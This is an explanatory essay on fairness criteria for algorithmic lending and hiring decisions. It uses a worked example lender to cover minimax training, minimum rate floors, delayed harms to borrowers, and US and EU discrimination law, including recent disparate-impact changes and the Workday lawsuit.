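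A lender could still satisfy these comparisons by levelling down, as their proponents acknowledge, harming the better-off group until the same share of each group has enough. The comparisons also leave open whether unequal shortfalls are always unjust, or only when some group's shortfall is too large. A lender that wants to help the worst-off would do better to identify them as individuals, by income or need, and then compare groups to find out whom it has missed.

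### Harms that affect every group

Narayanan complains that the focus on relative discrimination has drawn attention away from other questions of justice. Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, it would still be doubtful whether a state may jail people for crimes they have not committed, or rely on a score that defendants can't easily understand or challenge. Equal error rates would not resolve these objections, which concern what the state owes every defendant.

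Companies advertise that their software for screening job applicants has passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has allowed an independent audit of whether the software predicts job performance. Journalists tested one program that rated applicants from videos and found that adding a bookshelf to the background produced a much higher score. Such a program could reject equal shares of men and women while rejecting all of them for reasons unrelated to the work.

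## Building a classifier that serves the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimizes total errors, so a small group has little influence on the result. Minimax training instead minimizes the error rate of whichever group has the highest, which applies maximin to error rates. A minimum rate constraint requires the classifier to reach a set rate in every group, such as approving at least 70% of good borrowers. Under either method, a designer gains nothing by making the better-off group worse off to close a gap.

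### Minimax training as a game

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, set up training as a game between two parts of one computer program. The "learner" fits models, and the "regulator" sets how much each group counts.

1. Each group starts with a weight equal to its share of the data.
2. The learner fits the model with the lowest weighted error.
3. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by e<sup>η × error</sup>, where *error* is the group's error rate under that model and η sets the size of the step.
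4. The learner fits a new model with the new weights, and the two repeat.

Suppose two groups of equal size have error rates of 30% and 10%, and η is 1. Their weights grow by factors of 1.35 and 1.11, so the first group's share of the total weight rises from 50% to 55%, and the next model has to fit that group a little better. The final classifier picks at random among the models from all the rounds. Diana and colleagues prove that with *K* groups, ln *K*/(2ε²) rounds bring the largest group error within ε of the lowest possible. For four groups and a margin of one percentage point, that is about 6,900 rounds. The proof assumes that the learner finds the best model every time. It can in linear regression, but for yes-or-no decisions it has to minimize a smoother substitute for the number of errors, so the guarantee may fail.

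No model that gives every group the same error rate can beat the minimax model for any group. The minimax model makes the highest group error rate as low as possible, so the shared rate can't be lower than that. Diana and colleagues compared the two approaches on 4,904 COMPAS records, with groups defined by race and by sex. Minimax training gave error rates between about 29.5% and 32.5%, while an existing method for equalizing errors gave every group 38% or 39%. These are errors on the training data, so they don't show how well either model would do with new defendants. Adding random mistakes for the better-served groups would probably have equalized the rates at about 32.5%, so the error above that level came from the particular method rather than from requiring equal rates.

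Diana and colleagues built on *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020), whose algorithm also reweights groups and refits the model. It shifts weight towards any group whose error is at least as high as the lowest maximum error found so far. The paper adds the condition that no other available model could reduce one group's error without increasing another's. Two models can have the same largest error while one has needlessly high errors for the other groups, and this condition rules that one out.

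A test of the method used clinical notes from intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital to predict which of them would die. The test divided the patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether they actually died.

| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5% | 19.0% |
| Equal sampling from each group | 79.4% | 66.8% |
| Minimax | 76.2% | 72.6% |

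The improvement is so large because the groups are defined partly by whether patients died. When most patients survive, a model can be accurate on average by predicting survival, but it is then wrong about the patients who die. Equal sampling, which is much simpler, achieved most of the gain. On US census income data, with groups defined by sex alone, minimax training of a linear model raised the worse-served group's accuracy only from 80.5% to 81.0%, which is within the variation between runs.

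### When networks memorize their training data

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) adapted minimax training to neural networks. Refitting a large network thousands of times would take too long, so the program updates the group weights and the network together. After each small batch of examples, it raises the weights of groups with a high loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. It then adjusts the network, giving more influence to examples from heavily weighted groups. This adds less than 5% to the running time.

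At first, the method did not help a network that learned to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. With or without it, the network correctly classified nearly every training photo in every group, but only 41.1% of new photos in its worst group. A large network can memorize its training data, which leaves the method no training errors to correct.

Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorization by stopping training early or by penalizing large values inside the network. Some training errors then remained, and the group weights began to have an effect. The table gives accuracy on new data for hair colour and two other tasks. The first is telling waterbirds from landbirds, in data where most waterbirds appear against water. The second is judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, in data where words like "never" usually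 accompany a contradiction.

| Task | Average: ordinary / robust | Worst group: ordinary / equal sampling / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0% / 93.5% | 63.7% / 88.0% / 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 94.9% / 92.9% | 47.8% / 83.3% / 88.9% |
| Sentences | 82.8% / 81.4% | 66.4% / 64.8% / 77.7% |

These were standard networks in 2019, and the exact figures are now mainly of historical interest. The gains were large for a small loss of average accuracy, but the researchers knew in advance which misleading shortcut each network would learn and defined the groups by it. For example, they put waterbirds on land in a separate group. A lender rarely knows in advance which shortcuts its program will learn.

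Small groups remain a problem even then, because a model that does well on a few training examples may not do well on new ones. The bird data had only 56 training photos of waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues gave small groups more weight in training by adding *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the group's size and *C* is a number the designer chooses. In one version of the bird task, this raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, but setting *C* too high helped small groups while hurting large ones.

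Memorization also explains the levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues cited from computer vision. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested a range of fairness methods on CelebA, with sex as the protected trait, and averaged the results over 13 attributes. All the existing methods lowered accuracy for both sexes. When a network is right about almost every training photo, its error rates on those photos are already equal, so there is nothing for a fairness rule to correct. The methods still narrowed the gaps on new photos, because they reduced accuracy more for the group the network had served better.

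Zietlow and colleagues' method creates more varied training data for the group with the lowest accuracy by blending a photo with similar ones to produce new faces. It was the only approach in the comparison that raised the worst group's accuracy. With men and women as the groups and 10,000 training photos, however, that accuracy rose only from 85.68% to 85.93%. With 160,000 photos and each sex split by the attribute to be predicted, it rose from 61.74% to 68.06%, but average accuracy fell from 87.37% to 85.77%. Ordinary techniques that distort photos at random can do at least as well. In a separate test, one of them raised the worst group's accuracy from 89.15% to 90.17%, while blending faces raised it to 89.63%. When the dataset isn't fixed, as it is in a benchmark, Zietlow and colleagues recommend collecting more data on the worst-served group, which is probably the better remedy.

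### When nobody knows the groups

Many services don't know which groups their users belong to. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies services that drive away the users they serve badly. When users from one group leave, that group supplies less data, so the next model serves it even worse. In one simulation, two groups began with equal numbers and similarly high accuracy, but after 500 rounds of ordinary training, one group had almost no users left.

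Their remedy requires only a guess at the smallest group's share of users. The program minimizes the average of

max(loss − η, 0)²,

where η is now a threshold. If η is 1, a user with a loss of 0.8 counts for nothing, a loss of 2 counts as 1 and a loss of 3 counts as 4. Attention therefore goes to the worst-served users, whoever they are, and Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a suitable threshold limits the average loss of every group above the assumed size.

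Researchers tested robust training on a program that suggests the next word as people type. Participants retyped tweets in African-American English or Standard American English and then answered a survey. With robust training, median satisfaction among those typing African-American English, the minority dialect, rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the program rose from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction fell slightly for Standard American English. The researchers used 1,000 survey responses to simulate how the user base would change, rather than following real users over time. The participants also didn't necessarily speak the dialect they were typing.

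Hashimoto and colleagues call the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not belong to any disadvantaged group. For example, the invented lender's least accurate predictions are for the 75 people with a score of 0.9 who would default and the 75 with a score of 0.1 who would repay. These people have only an unlikely outcome in common, and giving them more weight would only make the scores less accurate. Someone could also deliberately distort the model by feeding it false records, which would look just like those of a badly served minority.

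### Setting a floor for every group

A minimum rate constraint avoids some of these difficulties because it can be applied to a finished score. Mittelstadt and colleagues adjust the cut-off separately for each group until every group reaches the minimum rate. If the invented lender sets a minimum true positive rate of 70%, group A already passes at 75%. In group B, the lender must approve 280 of the 400 people who would repay, 55 more than it does now. Half the people scored 0.5 repay, so it makes 110 extra loans, chosen by lottery from the 250 people in B with that score. Nobody in A loses a loan, and the lender's return falls from 450 to 340.

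The lender can't reduce this cost by refusing people in A, because refusing someone scored 0.9 would lose it another 0.6 without improving B's rate. Under equal opportunity, by contrast, refusing 125 people in A was the cheapest way to comply.

A higher floor eventually affects both groups:

| Floor on the true positive rate | Extra loans, A / B | Lender's return |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 / 110 | 340 |
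| 75% | 0 / 150 | 300 |
| 80% | 60 / 190 | 200 |

Each percentage point costs the lender 8 until B catches up with A, and 20 after that. Mittelstadt and colleagues found a similar pattern when they set a minimum selection rate for men and women in the US census data. As they raised the minimum, the women's rate rose alone until it reached the men's, and then both rose together. Levelling up usually reduced accuracy more than an ordinary equality constraint did for the same reduction in the gap. These results also come from training data. Mittelstadt and colleagues leave the choice of minimum to whoever can judge the harms in a particular case.

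The lender's policy depends on knowing each applicant's group. If the lender couldn't use that information, it would have to hold the same lottery for everyone scored 0.5, making 220 extra loans instead of 110, and its return would fall to 230. Minimax training needs group labels only to fit the model, which can then make predictions without them.

Floors are easier for an outsider to check. Hertweck and colleagues point out that maximin requires a comparison with the feasible alternatives, while the actual distribution is enough to judge whether everyone has enough. An auditor with data on outcomes could therefore confirm that each group's true positive rate is at least 70%, but couldn't confirm that a model is minimax without knowing what other models were possible. A floor on the true positive rate is also easy to abuse, since approving everyone produces a rate of 100%. A lender would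 lose money by doing that, but a court that detains people bears little of the harm from its false positives and would need a limit on those too.

### One unpredictable group

Some groups have a high error rate because their outcomes are hard to predict, and minimax training can then sacrifice everyone else for a tiny gain. Suppose a designer has two models:

| | Error in group 1 | Error in group 2 |
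|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 30% |
| Model 2 | 41% | 10% |

Minimax training chooses the first option, which lowers the first group's error rate by one percentage point but triples the second group's. The regulator can't distinguish errors caused by neglect from errors caused by chance, so it keeps adding weight to the group with the most errors.

Martinez and colleagues show when this conflict arises. They split a group's loss into a part that no model could remove, given the available information, and a part that comes from sharing a model with other groups. The second part disappears if the model is flexible enough, there is plenty of data, and the features either reveal each person's group or predict the outcome in the same way for everyone. The groups may still have unequal losses, but no group has to accept a higher loss for another's sake. In other cases, better features for the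 unpredictable group would help more than giving that group extra weight.

The designer can also relax the minimax requirement. A second algorithm from Diana and colleagues minimizes overall error while keeping every group's error below a ceiling the designer sets. With a ceiling of 41%, it would select the second model in the table.

A ceiling on the worst group's false positive rate can also be too strict. On the COMPAS data, the model with the fewest errors overall had a false positive rate of about 37% in its worst group. A ceiling of zero forces the model to label nobody high-risk, which misclassifies 44% of people. Diana and colleagues suggest 5% as a possible compromise, but that model still misclassifies 39% of people, which is little better than labeling everybody low-risk.

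### Low error and welfare

The group with the highest error rate is not necessarily the worst off. In the US census data, Martinez and colleagues' ordinary linear model correctly classified 92.3% of women and 80.5% of men, so minimax training prioritized men. The model was probably more accurate for women because few women in the data had high incomes, so predicting a low income for them was usually correct. Yet when Mittelstadt and colleagues trained a classifier on the same dataset, it gave women positive decisions at a much lower rate than men. If those decisions had been loans, minimax training would have prioritized the group that was already getting more of them.

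It would not help group B either. The lender's error rate is 20% in both groups, and no other policy could lower it in either. Approving someone scored 0.5 is as likely to be a mistake as refusing them, so the rate would remain 20% whether the lender approved all 250 such people in B or none. Both policies would be equally good solutions to a minimax program, although approving all 250 would give loans to 125 more people who would repay. A designer who wants to help those people has to count wrongful refusals separately, or measure what each decision is worth to the person who receives it.

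### When a loan hurts its borrower

A loan can also leave its borrower worse off. Hashimoto and colleagues cite *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) as showing that meeting a fairness criterion at one time does not ensure fairness later. In lending, one reason is that repaying a loan improves the borrower's credit record, while defaulting damages it and makes the next loan harder to get. A policy that gives a group more loans can therefore lower the group's average credit standing if enough of the borrowers default.

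Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's standing by 1, and being refused one leaves it unchanged. The effect on group B then depends on how much a default lowers a borrower's standing.

| Policy | Borrowers in B who repay / default | Total change if default takes 2 | Total change if default takes 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off | 225 / 25 | 175 | 212.5 |
| Floor of 70% | 280 / 80 | 120 | 240 |
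| Equal opportunity | 300 / 100 | 100 | 250 |
| Statistical parity | 350 / 150 | 50 | 275 |

The order of the policies reverses between the last two columns. If a borrower gains 1 by repaying and loses *c* by defaulting, a loan helps them on average only when their chance of repaying is above *c*/(1 + *c*). That threshold is 67% when *c* is 2 and 33% when *c* is 0.5. All the extra loans go to people with a 50% chance of repaying, so on average they harm borrowers when *c* is 2 and help them when *c* is 0.5. When *c* is 2, the 70% floor leaves the lender 110 worse off and the group it was meant to help 55 worse off.

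*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) identifies cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness make certain subgroups significantly worse off. A minimum approval rate can't detect such harm, because it counts every loan as a benefit, regardless of what happens to the borrower afterward.

The lender could instead set the floor on the change in borrowers' standing. This would require finding out how default affects people, for example by following earlier borrowers for several years. Some borrowers would lose even if the total change were favourable. Of the 110 extra borrowers under the 70% floor, 55 default, and each ends up worse off than if the lender had refused them. Gentler terms for missed payments would reduce that loss.

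## Checking what discrimination law permits

Under the 70% floor, someone in group B with a score of 0.5 has a 44% chance of a loan, while someone in group A with the same score has no chance. The floor narrows the gap between the groups, but an American court might find that it unlawfully discriminates against people in A. US law restricts both how a decision-maker treats individuals and how its rules affect groups, so a change made to comply with one restriction can violate the other.

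### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that harms a protected group without justification. The ban on disparate treatment prevents discrimination in the narrow sense. Liability for disparate impact partly corrects outcomes, but it allows any gap that the decision-maker can justify, and it doesn't help people who are badly off for reasons unrelated to a protected trait.

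The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power had made a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test a condition of employment. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both excluded Black applicants disproportionately. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court still ruled against the company, holding that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, applies to the consequences of hiring practices as well as the intent behind them.

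Congress wrote a version of this test into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, describes three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
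3. The person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Title VII doesn't cover loans, but the invented lender illustrates the steps. Its single cut-off approves people in B at half the rate of those in A, which would probably satisfy the first step. At the second, the lender could answer that its scores are accurate and that it loses money on anyone scored 0.5. The case would then depend on the alternatives. Suppose the lender could cheaply use bank-account records to identify which people scored 0.5 would repay. It could then approve 125 more people in each group, raising its return from 450 to 700 and B's selection rate from 50% of A's to 60%. It would have trouble defending a refusal to use those records. The equal-opportunity lottery is a much weaker alternative, because it costs the lender 150 and depends on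 each applicant's group.

### The four-fifths rule

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII. In 1978, it and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate (EEOC, 2024). The rule is for hiring, so the figures here only illustrate the arithmetic.

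| Policy | Selection rate, A / B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off | 50% / 25% | 0.5 |
| Floor of 70% | 50% / 36% | 0.72 |
| Equal opportunity | 50% / 40% | 0.8 |
| Equalized odds | 56% / 44% | 0.79 |
| Statistical parity | 50% / 50% | 1 |

Equal opportunity narrowly passes. Equalized odds gives loans to 40 more people in B but narrowly fails, because it also approves more people in A. The rule does nothing to discourage levelling down, since the lender could pass by refusing 188 of the safest applicants in A without approving anyone new in B.

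The guidelines treat four-fifths as a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance would produce a gap of 10 percentage points less than once in 10,000 times, so reaching 0.8 would not by itself make the equal-opportunity policy safe. A larger gap may not count when there are few applicants. If each group had ten applicants and the lender approved five in A, approving three in B instead of four would lower the ratio from 0.8 to 0.6.

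Under the guidelines, employers also have to look for alternatives with less adverse impact when they study a test's validity. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. This search is easier with software than with written exams, because a designer can train many models on the same data and compare them.

The invented lender cannot reach a ratio of 0.8 without losing money if it uses its present scores and ignores group membership. Approving everyone scored 0.5 or above raises the ratio only to 0.67 and loses 50. Also approving a third of the people scored 0.1 would raise the ratio to 0.8, but the total loss would be 700. A lender worried about the ratio would therefore be tempted to use a separate rule for B.

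### Separate rules for each group

Giving in to that temptation could be disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam on which white candidates had done better than others, because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was itself unlawful discrimination, since the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would have lost such a suit.

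A lottery open only to people in B uses group membership more directly than New Haven did, because the lender considers it in each decision. For employment tests, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids using different cut-offs by race or sex. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lenders from discriminating by race or sex but, as the NCLC explains, lets them set up special programs for economically disadvantaged groups. A federal rule that took effect in July 2026 practically ends those programs for for-profit lenders.

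In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* against universities that considered applicants' race in admissions. The case was not about lending, but according to a legal summary on Mondaq, the consumer finance regulator cited it when restricting special credit programs.

Lawyers generally see less risk in changes made before anyone has applied. In *Ricci*, the Court said that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. Pauline Kim, in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), argues that an employer may likewise audit a program and change it for future applicants. On this view, the lender could use group labels to test several models, look for better data, then deploy a model that ignores group membership. This is compatible with recent advice from the employers' lawyer Randi Hyatt,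 quoted by ESG Dive, to keep lawful equal-opportunity work while making sure that protected traits are not selection criteria.

The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view, regarding even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a lender might break the law by choosing one of two equally accurate models because it approved more people in group B, although the Uniform Guidelines tell employers to prefer the procedure with less adverse impact. Helping the poorest applicants in both groups is safer because low income is not a protected trait, but on the Office's view the lender's reason would still matter.

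### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The Justice Department dropped it from its rules for recipients of federal funds that December. The Education Department followed in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August.

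The change that matters most to the lender is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's removal, in April 2026, of the provisions supporting disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments and most commenters opposed the rule. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* describes it as unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the statute. The lawyers on Mondaq advise lenders to continue disparate-impact analysis, because the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still impose liability. A mortgage lender therefore has more reason to check its selection rates than one that makes only personal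 loans.

In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's employment guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers towards decisions based on race. The Office would keep disparate impact only as a way of uncovering likely intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The person suing would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap between groups and that an alternative would work equally well.

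The lender's figures support part of this argument, since a lottery reserved for group B is the obvious way to reach a ratio of 0.8. But a lender with accurate scores and a sensible cut-off has a good defence at the second step, so it would not need the lottery. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC until 2025, makes this point in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). The law forbids only unjustified impact, and it protects people of every race and sex. In 2021, the EEOC used it to win relief for women refused truck-driving jobs because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the work.

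The opinion also fits awkwardly with *Griggs*. It lists aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements as presumptively job-related, but those are close to the requirements that the Supreme Court struck down there. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that intentional discrimination was a serious risk at Duke Power, although the Court accepted that none had occurred.

Such an opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. It doesn't amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. The four-fifths rule is less secure. Seyfarth lists the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the rule, among the EEOC's planned rule changes, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw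 decades-old hiring guidelines.

### State laws and the Workday case

In September 2026, however, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, Illinois and New York, issued *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They maintain that disparate-impact liability remains lawful and enforceable, and that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite statutes. The guidance creates no new duties, but it signals that these states will keep enforcing existing ones.

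Some states and cities also have rules specifically for AI. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whatever their intent. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), a Connecticut law in force since October prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. New York City requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's, as under the four-fifths rule, but the city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low ratio and still comply.

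The best-known lawsuit over AI hiring tools is *Mobley v. Workday*, which tests whether a company that supplies screening software can be liable for discrimination. The plaintiffs allege discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. In May 2025, the court provisionally let the age claim go forward as a group action, and more than 15,000 people have joined. Law360 reports a later ruling that claims under California law may also proceed (*Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

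On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse class status for the other claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday argues that employers make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It adds that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This point is weak because most job applications end that way, and similar stories can't show whether rejection rates differed. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

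Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contain no ages. Without them, nobody can calculate selection rates by age. Leaving a protected trait out of the records may help a company avoid disparate treatment, but it makes disparate impact much harder to detect.

### European Union law

EU law allows more room to correct outcomes, though it too limits group preferences. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. EU law has no four-fifths rule, so courts judge the size of the disadvantage case by case. The rules on race and sex cover services such as loans, while those on age, religion, disability and sexual orientation cover only employment.

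Direct discrimination is much harder to justify, even with accurate statistics. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on risk data.

Member states may take "positive action" to offset disadvantages, but the court has limited this in cases about hiring women. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected automatic priority for women over equally qualified men. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar preference that left room to consider each candidate's circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that could favour a less qualified candidate. By analogy, a lottery open only to people in B would be doubtful, and approving people scored 0.5 in B while refusing people scored 0.9 in A would be even harder to defend.

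To check for indirect discrimination, a lender needs data on protected traits, but EU privacy law restricts the use of data on race, religion and health. The EU's AI Act makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include most credit-scoring and hiring software, when using such data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The exception does not permit a lender to use an applicant's race when deciding on a loan. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 and extending the exception to other AI systems.

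The choice of measure for those data is also a legal question. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell call a metric "bias preserving" if a classifier that perfectly reproduced the recorded outcomes would always satisfy it. Equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity are all bias preserving. If a company's records show whom prejudiced managers hired, a program that copied those managers exactly would pass all three. Statistical parity is "bias transforming", because the same program would fail it whenever the managers had hired the groups at different rates. Wachter and colleagues argue that, because EU law aims at substantive equality, anyone who relies on a bias-preserving metric should have to justify the inequality it leaves in place.

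The argument is strongest when the records contain past decisions, or arrests that stand in for crimes, and weaker for the invented lender, whose records show who would really repay. Wachter and colleagues prefer conditional demographic disparity, which compares groups' shares of acceptances and rejections among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. The result depends on what counts as legitimate. The lender's single cut-off produces no disparity among applicants with the same score, but a large one among all applicants.

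## Making the choice and testing it in use

A designer who has to pick a criterion can work through the issues as a series of questions, in an order where each answer narrows the next:

1. Should a classifier make this decision at all, and does it predict the right thing?
2. Who bears each kind of error, and how much does it hurt them?
3. Why do the groups differ?
4. Is the aim equality between groups, priority for the worst-off or a minimum for everyone?
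5. Which measures can hold together, and which are lawful?
6. How large a gap is tolerable, and who may object to it?

Hertweck and colleagues propose a similar list of questions: what the decision-maker gains, what the people it decides about gain, which groups to compare, what gives people an equal claim, which distribution is just, and how much the decision-maker should give up to achieve it. Their list starts from an already trained model, so it leaves out the question of what the model should predict. A wrong answer to that question can make every later check misleading.

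### What the program predicts

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, programs like it score about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, the program automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%.

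The program did not use race, and its scores were well calibrated as predictions of the cost of each patient's care. In the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 the following year for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But the hospital wanted to find the patients who most needed help, and the scores were poorly calibrated for need. At the cut-off for extra care, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, so accurate predictions of cost understated how ill Black patients were. The reasons for the lower cost probably include poorer access to care and less trust in doctors.

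In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No program could match this in practice, because the simulation used the patients' actual health in the year being predicted. A second experiment is a better guide to what a designer could achieve. The researchers trained new programs on the same data to predict different things. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group when the program predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. But the group chosen by predicted flare-ups accounted for only 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the group chosen by predicted cost.

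Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random from those with the same scores.

A program can also look fair because it is bad at its task. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of résumé screening, criticizes audits for assuming that the tool is competent. A screener that can't tell good candidates from bad ones may treat every group alike.

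### The lending case, answered twice

The invented lender predicts repayment, which is close to what it cares about. A bank that trained its program on past loan officers' approvals would instead be predicting the officers' decisions. Wrongly refusing a loan hurts the applicant, while a default costs the lender 3 and also lowers the borrower's standing.

The table compares the policies. The last column gives the total change in borrowers' standing across both groups, with 1 added for each repaid loan and either 2 or 0.5 subtracted for each default. The bottom row assumes that bank-account records would show which of the people with a score of 0.5 would repay.

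| Policy | Approved, A / B | False negative rate, A / B | False positive rate, A / B | Lender's return | Borrowers' standing if a default takes 2 / 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off | 500 / 250 | 25% / 44% | 12.5% / 4.2% | 450 | 525 / 637.5 |
| Parity at 25% | 250 / 250 | 62.5% / 44% | 6.3% / 4.2% | 300 | 350 / 425 |
| 70% floor, lottery in B only | 500 / 360 | 25% / 30% | 12.5% / 13.3% | 340 | 470 / 665 |
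| 70% floor, lottery in both groups | 610 / 360 | 16% / 30% | 26.3% / 13.3% | 230 | 415 / 692.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 500 / 400 | 25% / 25% | 12.5% / 16.7% | 300 | 450 / 675 |
| Equalized odds | 560 / 440 | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% | 200 | 400 / 700 |
| Parity at 50% | 500 / 500 | 25% / 12.5% | 12.5% / 25% | 200 | 400 / 700 |
| Single cut-off with better data | 625 / 375 | 4% / 12.5% | 12.5% / 4.2% | 700, less the cost of the data | 775 / 887.5 |

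Suppose the gap is unjust because employers have long turned away people in B, who have less secure incomes as a result. The scores are still accurate, but because of this injustice, many people in B who would repay can't show it. That gives the lender a reason to approve more of them but no reason to refuse anyone in A, so a floor fits the aim better than equality does.

A lottery reserved for group B reaches a floor of 70% with the smallest loss, but US law probably forbids it. Opening the lottery to everyone scored 0.5 doubles the loss. It also helps group A, so the gap in false negative rates narrows only from 19 percentage points to 14.

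The table's last column shows that the open lottery helps borrowers overall only if a default does them little harm. Either way, the lender should look for better data first. It could spend up to 250 on the records and still earn at least as much as it does now. If no such records exist, the lender's owners can fairly object to giving up nearly half their return to repair an injustice that employers caused. A public subsidy for the extra loans would meet that objection.

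Suppose instead that B consists of applicants under 30, who have had less time to save, and that most of them will have scores like A's when they are older. The gap between the groups is then not unjust, so the lender can keep the single cut-off as long as it checks that a score means the same thing in both groups.

That still leaves the 175 people in B who would repay but whom the lender refuses. Being refused hurts them just as much whatever the cause of the gap, and it also hurts the 150 people in A in the same position. If the lender counts that harm, it should count it for everyone. As calculated earlier, a harm of 2 for each wrongful refusal would lower the cut-off to 0.5 in both groups. The lender should therefore consider the cause of the gap when deciding whether to narrow it, and the harm of refusal when deciding how strict to be with any applicant.

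Neither version helps the 750 applicants with a score of 0.1. A loan improves their standing on average only if a default lowers it by less than about 0.11, which is unlikely. A lender or government that gave priority to these applicants would have to offer something other than an ordinary loan, such as debt advice or a grant.

Hertweck and colleagues suggest scoring every possible decision rule on both fairness and the decision-maker's return. A rule drops out if another does better on one and no worse on the other. The decision-maker then chooses among the rest, knowing how much of one they must give up to gain more of the other.

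The fairness score determines which rules the comparison eliminates. If the score measures the gap in selection rates, parity at 25% remains, because it has no gap and returns more than parity at 50%. If it measures borrowers' standing, parity at 25% is eliminated, because equal opportunity returns the same 300 and leaves borrowers better off. The comparison helps find wasteful rules, but only after someone has answered the earlier questions.

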